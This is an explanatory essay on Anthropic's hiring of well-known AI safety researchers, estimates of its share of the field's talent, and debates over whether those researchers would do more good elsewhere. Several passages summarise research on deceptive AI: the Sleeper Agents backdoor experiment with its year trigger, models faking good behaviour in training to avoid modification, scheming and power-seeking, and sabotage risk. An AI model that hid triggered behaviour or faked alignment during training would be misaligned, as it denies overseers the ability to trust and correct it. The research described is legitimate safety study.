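# Anthropic's hiring of prominent AI safety researchers and the worry that it absorbs the field

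## Which well-known safety researchers has Anthropic hired, and from where?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its Claude models. Its founders were early employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, they left in late 2020, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety research. They started Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei is the chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei is the president. Investors valued the company at $60 billion in January 2025. It went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

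Anthropic is a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models, and it also employs people to study what could go wrong with them. It calls itself an AI safety and research company on its *Alignment* page. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, including when the system becomes too capable for them to check its work easily. Anthropic's Alignment team trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, tests whether the models stay that way in unusual circumstances, and designs the persona that Claude presents to users. A safety researcher who joins Anthropic can therefore study its newest models, but also works for a company whose products are part of the danger.

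Most of the people discussed here belong to the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and forum writers who treat catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. Much of their debate takes place on two public sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. LessWrong serves the rationalist community, whose members write about how to reason well and were worried about AI long before chatbots existed. The AI safety community was broadly friendly to Anthropic from the start. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, pointed engineers towards jobs there, and some of the movement's rich backers invested. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, invested $500 million before collapsing, as Mathews and Goldman note.

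An AI safety researcher, for the purpose of keeping count, is someone whose main work is preventing serious harm from advanced AI, whether through technical research, through evaluating models or through policy. That excludes some of Anthropic's most famous recruits. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined in May 2026 to work on pretraining, the huge first training run that gives a model its general knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* adds that he would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. That is work on making models more capable, and Karpathy does not belong in a tally of safety hires. These seven do:

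| Researcher | Joined | Came from | Work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | 2021, as a co-founder | OpenAI | Interpretability |
| Evan Hubinger | January 2023 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Heads Alignment Stress-Testing |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | Leads alignment science |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | OpenAI | Alignment research; gone by February 2025 |
| Holden Karnofsky | January 2025 | Carnegie Endowment, and before that Open Philanthropy | Responsible Scaling Policy |
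| Joe Carlsmith | November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Claude's character and constitution |
| Arthur Conmy | June 2026 | Google DeepMind | Research |

Olah became known at Google and then OpenAI for his work on interpretability, research into what the individual parts of a neural network compute. He left OpenAI with Anthropic's other founders, so he was a co-founder rather than a hire.

For the other six, the previous employer matters more than the date. Hiring a researcher from OpenAI or Google DeepMind doesn't change the number of people working outside frontier companies, while hiring one from a nonprofit or a funder reduces it by one. The complaint that Anthropic drains other institutions of their safety talent could be based on either kind of hire, but the complaint that it leaves too few outsiders to judge the company can only be based on hires from nonprofits and funders.

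### From rival companies

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI got the most attention. He had earlier worked at DeepMind, where he built early versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. At OpenAI he and Ilya Sutskever led the "Superalignment" team, which Fortune (2024) described as a group working to make sure AI does no harm. The team focused on AI smarter than the people who make it.

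Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, after disagreeing with its leaders for some time about the company's priorities. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (CBS News, *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*), and he joined Anthropic later that month. Fortune (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after the previous year's board fight might be helping rivals attract researchers.

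Leike said he was joining to "continue the superalignment mission", and he named three lines of work for his new team. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to check work that is too complicated for them to judge unaided. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers use a weak model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than they are. Automated alignment research means getting AI systems to do the safety research themselves. The programme has changed little since. Leike's team now studies how to align an automated alignment researcher, and has added work on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards.

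John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed in August 2024. According to CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’*, he helped lead OpenAI's post-training team, which turned raw models into the ones people used in ChatGPT. He was also OpenAI's head of alignment science when he left. He is less clearly a safety researcher than Leike, since most of his reputation comes from making models work well.

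His reasons were milder too. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) quotes a note to colleagues in which Schulman wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, alongside people deeply engaged with the same topics. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support at OpenAI, whereas Leike had blamed the company's treatment of safety. The two heads of safety work left OpenAI for Anthropic within three months of each other. A departing co-founder has reasons to be polite, so we can't tell from the note which of them described OpenAI more accurately. But Schulman's move is only weak evidence that safety researchers were fleeing the company.

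Schulman left Anthropic after about six months. Fortune (2025) reported on 6 February 2025, citing two unnamed sources, that he had left to join a new startup led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The startup launched later that month as Thinking Machines Lab. Fortune could not find out why he left Anthropic.

Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher known for work on automated circuit discovery, joined Anthropic from Google DeepMind in June 2026. A circuit is a small set of connected parts inside a neural network that together carry out a task. Researchers used to find circuits by hand. Conmy and his co-authors wrote a procedure that removes connections one at a time and keeps only those the task depends on.

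At least one more hire from OpenAI is not in the table. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how a chatbot should respond to users showing signs of mental health trouble, has joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to Field in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. Vallone studied harm to users of today's products, which is quite different from the catastrophes that concern the AI safety community.

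None of these moves took anyone out of a nonprofit, a university or a funder. They may well have weakened the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is a real harm if those companies also build dangerous systems, but that is a different problem from losing independent judges. Leike, however, had already resigned from OpenAI when he joined Anthropic. He could have joined or founded a nonprofit instead, so the independent sector still missed a possible recruit.

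### From nonprofits and funders

Evan Hubinger was the first of Anthropic's famous recruits. He came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit about as far outside the industry as any group in the field, which was studying the dangers of superhuman AI long before the subject was respectable. He had been a research fellow there for three years, after a short time at OpenAI. When he left, he said that he had nothing in particular against MIRI, that he did not endorse everything Anthropic did, and that his beliefs about AI safety had not substantially changed.

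He was known for theory. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which he wrote with four others in 2019, describes a problem that can arise when developers adjust a model until it scores well on some objective. The resulting model may be pursuing a different goal that happened to produce good scores. If it understood its situation, it might even behave well during training to keep the developers from changing it.

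At Anthropic, Hubinger looked for the same thing in real models. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues trained language models to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appeared. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Hubinger went on to set up the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which does much the same work an outside critic of AI companies might do. Its job is to attack Anthropic's own alignment methods and evaluations and show by experiment how they could fail.

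Accounts of Hubinger's current role differ. In September 2026 he commented publicly on the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher. Writing about that exchange, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described him as the leader of alignment science at Anthropic, while Ali (2026) called him the current Head of Alignment Stress-Testing. MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, also gives the stress-testing title in its profile *Evan Hubinger*. That title is almost certainly right, because Leike leads alignment science as a whole.

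Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, but the company did not announce it. The news became public when he updated his LinkedIn profile, and Mathews and Goldman reported it in February after a company spokesperson confirmed it. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with Dario Amodei. His title is "member of technical staff", and he reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary policy on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable.

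Karnofsky did a great deal to build the independent side of the field. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and then Open Philanthropy, which has been among the largest funders of work on AI risk since 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He ran Open Philanthropy as chief executive and later as co-chief executive. According to Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, his last post before Anthropic was as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, where he wrote about voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He then worked on designing that policy at Anthropic.

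Karnofsky's move was formally a clear departure from the independent sector, but it was a smaller loss of independent judgement. He was already married to one of Anthropic's founders, so readers of his Carnegie work had reason to discount anything favourable he wrote about the company. He had also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the beginning of 2019 and later led its "worldview investigations" team, which examined the beliefs about AI behind the organisation's spending. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that the early summary of these beliefs was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." His own reports were mostly about the last of these. In one, he examined whether advanced AI systems would seek power in ways that end in catastrophe. Another was about scheming, in which a model fakes good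 behaviour during training to gain power later. He left at the end of October 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to design Claude's character and its "constitution", the document that sets out how the model should think and behave.

The team Carlsmith left had an unusual aim. He writes that a thoughtful person who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff was supposed to be able to follow their reasoning about AI, and either be persuaded or show them where it went wrong. The team knew most readers would never check, but wanted them to be able to. A funder can pay for seven years of such work because it has no model to sell. Carlsmith's colleagues on the project, including Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, had published much of its research, so his departure did not end this kind of work, though it did remove the person who had led it.

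Of the six later recruits, Leike, Schulman and Conmy came from rival companies, and Hubinger, Karnofsky and Carlsmith came from independent organizations. Schulman left so soon that he hardly adds to the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic, and Karnofsky's family ties mean that he was never much of an outside check on the company. Hubinger and Carlsmith, who joined nearly three years apart, are clear losses to the independent sector.

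Leike, Schulman and Conmy were known chiefly for technical work on models, while the people from independent bodies, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and to a large extent Hubinger, were known for written argument about how dangerous AI might be and what to do about it. Karnofsky and Hubinger have since used that skill in Anthropic's assessments of itself. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible chance of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky was one of the report's four authors, and Hubinger was one of its two internal reviewers. The only outside review came from METR, an independent nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems.

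## How much of the safety field's talent works at Anthropic?

Two members of the AI safety community have estimated Anthropic's share of the field's talent, and both put it above half. Both estimates weight each person by judged ability, so one outstanding researcher might count for as much as several ordinary ones. A handful of famous recruits can't show how large Anthropic's share is, since hundreds of less well-known people do similar work elsewhere.

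A LessWrong commenter guessed that Anthropic employs around 55% of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism. The commenter had first said "more than half" while arguing that it was fair to lump effective altruists together with Anthropic's leadership. Because people tend to defer to their employer, the commenter argued, the movement and the company were closely tied. Someone else doubted the number, especially if it included people who don't do technical work. The commenter replied that they had made spreadsheets over the years and run the number by a bunch of other people, and would now guess around 55%. Listing organisations with full-time safety staff had given a result well above 50%, but the commenter thought that was an overcount.

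The estimate took more work than most forum claims get. But the spreadsheets are private, so readers can't see who is on them, how the commenter scored each person, or what adjustment brought "well above 50%" down to 55%. The estimate also covers only safety people in effective altruism, so it may leave out, for example, a professor who works on making models robust to attack but has never been to an effective altruism conference.

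The other estimate comes from an April 2026 LessWrong post, which its author wrote very quickly for a writing residency. The post lists reasons to be more pessimistic about AI than in 2024, one of which is that the community has put most of its investment into Anthropic. The author thinks Anthropic probably had more skill-weighted safety talent than any other organisation in 2024, but less than half of the total, and that it clearly had a majority by 2026. The author cites Anthropic's commercial success and several outflows of talent from OpenAI as causes, but gives no percentage or method.

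The two estimates agree, but they shouldn't count as independent. Both come from people in the same small community, who read the same forums and probably share many opinions about which researchers are good. The first commenter had also been checking the 55% figure with others. It's quite possible that both were repeating a view already going around.

### What the headcounts show

The Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates how many people at the big AI companies focus on safety. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

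Mentat puts roughly 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. It has no separate figure for Anthropic, but this leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. If all of them worked at Anthropic, it would have about 46% of the total for these four companies. The real share must be lower, because Google DeepMind certainly employs some safety staff.

If the OpenAI figure is right, this is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic doesn't employ a majority of the field by headcount. But the figure comes from a summary, and Mentat points out that the count leaves "safety" undefined. Alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, dealing with abusive users and writing policy are different jobs, and a company with as many customers as OpenAI needs a lot of people for some of them. The 200 may include many people whom LessWrong users wouldn't call AI safety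 researchers.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) listed the organisations working on AI safety, including nonprofits, university groups and government institutes, and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The totals were about 600 people doing technical safety work and another 500 on governance, policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. OpenAI has 15 technical and 10 non-technical people, a total of 25, which is an eighth of Mentat's figure.

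Anthropic employs 40 of the 600 technical people on the list, or about 7%. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, has more, with 50. METR has 31, Google DeepMind has 30, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, has 29. Most of the rest work in dozens of groups with 20 people or fewer.

McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. One commenter was surprised by how small the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He added that he might be underestimating companies that had grown so quickly, and that he could have missed many employees who work on safety some of the time. The non-technical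 list includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind but omits Anthropic, which must be an undercount because Karnofsky works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The figure of 40 is therefore probably too low. In the LessWrong argument that produced the 55% figure, a commenter mentioned more than 200 people worried about AI risk who had gone to work at Anthropic or to engage in internal politics at OpenAI. Some of them presumably build products or train models. Counting every worried employee gives a far bigger number for Anthropic than counting only members of safety teams, which might explain much of the gap between the forum estimates and McAleese's list.

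McAleese's total also has errors in both directions. Commenting on the EA Forum version of his post, an academic objected that it counts people at AI safety organisations and misses many university researchers who do the same work without using the label. The academic suggested looking for more in Chinese research institutes. A commenter from a centre with 25 people on the non-technical list thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. The academic expected the undercounting to be the larger error. If so, correcting only Anthropic's number would make its share look too big.

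None of this can test the claim that Anthropic went from the largest share in 2024 to a majority in 2026. McAleese assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since its founding year, so he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010 and 40 at Anthropic in 2021. He accepts that this makes the early totals too high, but it also means his graphs can't show one organisation growing faster than another. Anthropic's prominent hires suggest that its share has gone up, but they are too few to show whether it became a majority.

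### How a minority becomes a majority

The forum estimates and the headcounts could all be roughly right, because weighting researchers by skill can change a company's share a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the field has 1,000 researchers and 200 of them work at one company, giving it 20% by headcount. If each of those 200 counts, on average, for as much as four researchers elsewhere, together they count for 800, the same as everyone else combined, and the company's share is 50%. With a weight of two its share would be 33%, and with a weight of ten it would be 71%.

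If a company has *n* researchers, the rest of the field has *m*, and the company's researchers have an average weight of *w* relative to everyone else, then the company's share of the field's talent is *wn* / (*wn* + *m*). This is more than half when *w* is greater than *m* / *n*. We can therefore use the real headcounts to work out how much better Anthropic's researchers would have to be, on average, for the majority claim to be true.

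| Who counts as the field | At Anthropic | Elsewhere | Share by headcount | Weight needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical list | 40 | 564 | 7% | 14 |
| The same list, with Olson's total for the four companies | At most 170 | At least 722 | At most 19% | At least 4.2 |
| The same again, plus non-technical staff elsewhere | At most 170 | At least 1,202 | At most 12% | At least 7.1 |

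The lower two rows combine counts made six months apart under different definitions, so they give only a sense of scale. They also use the highest number for Anthropic that Mentat's summary allows. Anthropic has probably hired more safety staff since March 2026, which would lower the necessary weights, but including the academics missing from McAleese's count would raise them.

A weight of four or more is a lot to accept without seeing the scores. The weight is an average over everyone Anthropic employs on safety, so having Olah, Leike and Hubinger isn't enough. Its average safety researcher would have to be worth at least four from a group that includes Google DeepMind, METR, the AI Security Institute and several good university labs. The weight could still be high, because research output is very uneven, and in most fields a few people produce a large part of the work that others build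 on. Anthropic can also offer its newest models to experiment on, which a nonprofit can't, so it probably gets to choose from strong applicants.

The scores may also be partly circular. People in the community judge one another largely by published work, and some of the most admired experiments need a frontier model. A researcher who joins Anthropic can run those experiments, which may raise their reputation. The weighting would then partly measure where somebody works rather than their ability.

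The majority claim is more plausible if the field is defined more narrowly. In the invented example, suppose that only 500 of the 1,000 researchers belong to the community, including all 200 at the company. The company then has 40% of the field before any weighting, and giving each of its researchers a weight of 1.5 brings its share to half. The 55% estimate is more plausible for this reason, since it covers only safety people in effective altruism. McAleese's list includes Peking University, Meta and the European AI Office, where probably few of the staff consider themselves effective altruists.

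Anthropic may well employ more than half of the technical safety talent within effective altruism, if the commenter is right about who is talented. Public counts suggest that it employs well under half of the people in AI safety as a whole, so the claim that it employs most of the field's talent depends on private opinions about ability. The April 2026 post makes the claim about "AI Safety talent" in general, which is the version with the least support.

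### Whether there is a community outside Anthropic

The same post also claims that the AI safety community no longer really exists independently of Anthropic. That wouldn't follow even if Anthropic certainly had a majority of the field's talent. In the example above, one company has half the weighted talent, but 800 researchers still work elsewhere.

One reader called the claim an exaggeration. This reader wrote that there are many AI safety organisations besides Anthropic, and that if the author meant too many of them are friendly to the company, they should say so. That would be a complaint about influence, which headcounts can't settle, because an organisation can be separate from Anthropic and still be reluctant to annoy it.

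Another reader suggested a different meaning, that no organisations besides Anthropic and its close partners are "live players", or groups able to change what happens. This reader thought that was false for governance, policy, forecasting and public opinion, but pretty plausible for technical work.

McAleese's figures support the reader's point about governance. They include 50 people at the European AI Office and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. He also found more than 300 researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. These figures don't measure how much those people achieve, but a European official doesn't need a job at Anthropic to regulate it. The April post's sequel, *Have we already lost?* (2026), is also more optimistic. One reason it gives is that government AI institutes and the safety teams at frontier AI companies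 have mostly survived since 2024, and many have expanded.

The case for working inside a big company is stronger for technical work. A third reader pointed out that most of the interesting or worrying behaviour of large language models doesn't appear in small ones. Outsiders can probably still make progress on the problems of frontier models without access to one, but it is much harder. The big companies also withhold some results or publish them late, so an outside researcher can spend months on a finding without knowing whether somebody inside a company already has it.

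Both of these problems make technical researchers dependent on frontier companies in general, so they would be just as bad if all of Anthropic's safety researchers worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind instead. Researchers can also work with a frontier company without being employed there, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. But outsiders can usually get a company's models or unpublished results only if the company agrees, so a formally independent technical group may still depend on Anthropic for part of its work.

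## Would these researchers do more good elsewhere?

A researcher can do useful work at Anthropic and still have been more useful somewhere else. Economists call the value of the best alternative the opportunity cost. For a safety researcher, it depends on what they would have achieved in the other job and how good a researcher each employer would have hired instead. Nobody can observe either, so most of the argument is about which alternatives researchers overlook.

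### Google DeepMind instead of Anthropic

In a short LessWrong post from late 2024, *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, alignment researcher Mark Xu described Google DeepMind as the neglected alternative. He thought DeepMind might well build the strongest models, because it had plenty of talent and Google owned its computers. Anthropic rented its computers, and a supplier such as Amazon might one day want them for its own models. Xu concluded that safety researchers should want DeepMind to have a strong safety team.

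Xu also suspected that safety researchers were biased towards Anthropic. Its stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place for them to work, and they may choose it even when they would have more impact at DeepMind. He had heard that many joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind, but he had no first-hand evidence of this.

One commenter replied that strong researchers gain from working together because they learn from one another and get better feedback. The commenter also guessed that Anthropic gave each safety researcher more computing power, and pointed out that a smaller, less bureaucratic company is easier to influence. Another commenter, who had spent at least tens of hours trying to understand and influence the cultures of Anthropic and DeepMind, thought Anthropic's was not yet good enough but might become so, while DeepMind's could no longer be fixed. Members of DeepMind's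 safety team agreed with Xu and invited readers to apply.

Another reply was that the answer depends on whether safety at a company is an "O-ring" process or a "Swiss cheese" one. In an O-ring process, every part has to work, so a few good researchers at a careless company achieve very little. In a Swiss cheese process, every safeguard has holes, but an extra layer catches some of what the others miss. Xu's argument is much stronger if safety is a Swiss cheese process, because an extra researcher then helps most at the company with the fewest layers.

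Some of the arguments on both sides are now out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #165* (2026) reports that Anthropic is adding five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, the supplier Xu worried about, and that DeepMind itself uses Claude. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, has written that it expects Anthropic's best internal models to speed up engineering more than OpenAI's do, though a reader questioned this. DeepMind is therefore a less obvious favourite to build the strongest models than it was in 2024. But Anthropic is also far bigger than it was then, and the idea that a new safety researcher can easily steer it is much less convincing.

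Xu's basic point, that every frontier company needs a good safety team, doesn't depend on which company is ahead. Conmy's move from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026 was the kind Xu thought too many researchers were making. Still, McAleese roughly counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at DeepMind, which isn't a very lopsided split. If safety researchers are misallocated between the two, the problem is probably which people work at each company rather than how many.

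Xu himself thought it mattered more whether a researcher joined a frontier company at all. He advised people to think hard about how such a job might look later, for example after an AI disaster that fell short of extinction. The public might then see former safety staff the way climate activists see people who worked for an oil company, even those who tried to cut its emissions.

A commenter replied by naming three people who had left frontier companies for respected public-interest jobs. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to a nonprofit and then to the US AI Safety Institute, Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of its British counterpart, and Beth Barnes founded METR after working at DeepMind and OpenAI. These examples show that a frontier company can train people who later strengthen the independent sector, but they don't refute Xu, who said he was warning about future perceptions. Schulman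 is also the only one of Anthropic's own famous recruits who has left, and he went to another AI company.

### What a nonprofit loses

A nonprofit that loses a senior researcher usually loses a supervisor as well as that person's own work. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that the shortage of senior people who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops. Organisations with the money to grow therefore turn away promising beginners and look for people who need hardly any supervision.

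Suppose a nonprofit has three senior researchers who each supervise four juniors. If one of the three leaves, the nonprofit loses one of its 15 staff but a third of its supervision. The other two can take on the four extra juniors and supervise everyone less well, or the nonprofit can shrink. The nonprofit also has fewer people to train the next senior researcher.

When a prominent researcher joins Anthropic, the rest of the field also loses a trusted referee. The employers MATS interviewed rely mainly on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. A well-known researcher's recommendation can therefore get a junior researcher a job that a good CV alone wouldn't.

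A prominent researcher who joins Anthropic is hard to replace. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open jobs at eight safety organisations on 17 June, excluding frontier companies. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles and 6% were open to people starting their careers. The sample is small, and advertised jobs may not reflect everything employers need, but the pattern agrees with the interviews. Bringing in experienced people from other industries is also slow. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals averaging 15 years' experience described the move into the field as the most complicated career change they had made.

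When Anthropic hires a mentor, the field doesn't lose all of that person's supervision, because they can still mentor people at Anthropic. The junior researchers who benefit are then more likely to be Anthropic's own, but some of them may leave later, as Barnes left OpenAI. MATS also reports that researchers can't do some safety work at all outside a frontier company. For example, a safeguard built into a commercial model has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and only the company's own staff can work on that system.

 

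Anthropic probably has many strong applicants, so when one turns it down, it can hire somebody nearly as good. A nonprofit that loses the same person may search for a year without finding a replacement. Where that is true, the researcher adds less to Anthropic than one would expect from their talent, and the nonprofit loses more when they leave. The exception is someone whose skills are so unusual that Anthropic has no good second choice either.

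Leaders in the field seem to want more of the work that people do outside companies. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend an invitation-only summit on existential risk answered a survey and agreed to share their answers. The survey asked them to choose up to three of 14 kinds of work that most deserved significantly more resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, pressure on companies, and US-China relations. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. Attendees who wrote memos for the event broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money.

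The organisers chose whom to invite, and one critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. People who run organisations are the ones who struggle to hire, so they may overrate the shortage of talent. A low rank for technical research doesn't mean that a good interpretability researcher should become a lobbyist. The result gives more reason to question the move to Anthropic for recruits from independent bodies, because their written arguments about AI risk are close to what the respondents wanted more of.

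### Whether safety work strengthens a dangerous company

Some critics object on more basic grounds that Anthropic makes the world more dangerous and good people shouldn't help it. A long LessWrong essay calls the company's early researchers "moderate accelerationists". Before founding Anthropic, Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he and his colleagues published papers showing how much models improved with scale, then started a competitor. The author argues that the race was not inevitable, because Google's executives were reluctant to invest heavily in language models until ChatGPT came out, and that no later safety work could make up for the lost time.

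The author also blames safety research for some of the acceleration. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Leike helped develop, made language models behave well enough to sell. Safety work at Anthropic today could have the same effect, since a model that reliably does what customers intend is a better product. The author says the criticism is probably not about the work of people who joined later, but asks them whether they are comfortable following their leaders.

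An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that the company was still an extraordinarily good place to help AI go well. The employee had written down personal conditions for quitting, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Another commenter asked what could count as a violation if the company was free to rewrite the policy when it became too burdensome. The employee's confidence also rests partly on information that isn't public, so outsiders can do little to check it. On the other hand, a safety researcher can't judge from what the founders did in 2020 whether joining now would do more good than harm.

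Mikhail Samin makes a more precise objection in *Anthropic employees* (2025). He writes that dozens of people who would refuse to make models more capable at OpenAI or DeepMind do that work at Anthropic because they think it is good for the world to have Anthropic at the frontier. He thinks they are wrong, and compares Anthropic's talk of safety to the nonprofit structure that once helped OpenAI recruit. He has no strong view on alignment work at Anthropic, and his objection applies to safety researchers only indirectly, if their presence makes the company look respectable to engineers who would otherwise stay away.

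awestover, a blogger who used to criticise Anthropic more harshly, now thinks that people who insist on doing capabilities work should do it there, with DeepMind as the second choice. This sounds like the opposite of Samin's view, but both could be right. An engineer who would otherwise join a more careless company may do less harm at Anthropic, while one who would otherwise have stayed out of AI adds to the race. Nobody has counted how many of each Anthropic employs. Samin gives no source for "dozens", either.

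A commenter who defended Anthropic put the world's spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion and on capabilities at $200 billion. If a company added $0.1 billion to each, safety spending would double while capabilities spending would rise by only 0.05%. Anthropic surely doesn't split its money evenly, but even if only one dollar in thirty went to safety, an extra $3 billion would double safety spending and raise capabilities spending by only about 1.5%.

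The calculation is inconclusive because it assumes that doubling a small safety effort does more good than slightly speeding up a huge capabilities effort does harm. Another commenter disputed this, arguing that alignment is far harder than building capable AI and that alignment research often advances capabilities. If that's right, doubling the safety budget might achieve almost nothing, and the harm from even a small acceleration would outweigh the benefit.

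Leaving Anthropic to start a safer company would probably make the race worse. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, posted for April Fools' Day in 2025, satirizes this idea. It presents a company with a nonprofit board that can fire the chief executive as a new idea, though OpenAI had such a board and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company. The post's complaints about Anthropic resemble ones people make seriously.

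### Why Karnofsky and Carlsmith went

Karnofsky gave his reasons in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks a competitive frontier company can reduce risk in ways that others can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, try out rules that governments might later make compulsory, and collect evidence about what the most powerful models do. One such safety measure is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters that make jailbreaks much harder.

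He also rejects the idea that AI companies are trapped in a race they would all like to leave. He says too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow slightly and the remaining companies would take most of the investment and talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, but doesn't think a slight slowdown would justify that result.

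A commenter in another LessWrong discussion made the counter-argument that a company in a race with fewer competitors has more reason to invest in safety, because it gets more of the benefit. If so, Anthropic's withdrawal might make the others somewhat more careful as well as a little slower. But this depends on the companies caring about the risk, which Karnofsky doubts.

Even if Karnofsky is right, his argument mostly shows that Anthropic should exist and compete. Anthropic will keep competing whether or not a researcher at METR accepts its offer, so the researcher has to decide whether one more safety researcher would do more good inside the company or outside it. Karnofsky himself says that not everyone should work at Anthropic and that other organisations do amazing work. He also admits that his own case is unusual, since his marriage means he could never offer the neutrality that gives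 a nonprofit its advantage.

Karnofsky's favourite comparison partly favours outsiders. Open Philanthropy funded campaigns that got food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, and he considers this its most successful programme. He concludes that cheap improvements are easier to win from companies than from governments, and wants people to find the equivalents for AI. But the egg campaigners decided what to ask for and put pressure on the companies from outside. Safety nonprofits can do the same when a measure doesn't require access to a frontier model.

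Part of his plan requires Anthropic to attract talent. He hopes that a company with a reputation for responsibility will find it easier to recruit, so its rivals will have to become more responsible to compete. Some concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic would then be a sign that the plan was working. But if the rivals don't respond, safety researchers will be concentrated at Anthropic without other companies becoming more responsible.

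Carlsmith addresses the worry about concentration more directly. He calls it a real concern and lists several forms it takes: group-think, reluctance to criticise Anthropic, unhealthy competition for status, talent that would be more useful spread out, and too much reliance on one company that might fail. He joined anyway because he thought the chance to help design Claude's character was notably better for him at Anthropic than anywhere else, and he says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on adding to the concentration.

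He raises a serious argument against the job himself. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their constitution, in which case improving the document won't help much. He replies that a model could also do great harm by following badly chosen instructions, and that the document matters for other risks, such as people misusing AI to seize power. That's a reasonable answer. Few people have both his training in philosophy and his years of work on AI risk. But he declines to say what he might otherwise have done, so readers can't compare the job with its alternatives. One commenter thought he could achieve more as a diplomat, lobbyist or public communicator working for an international treaty on advanced AI.

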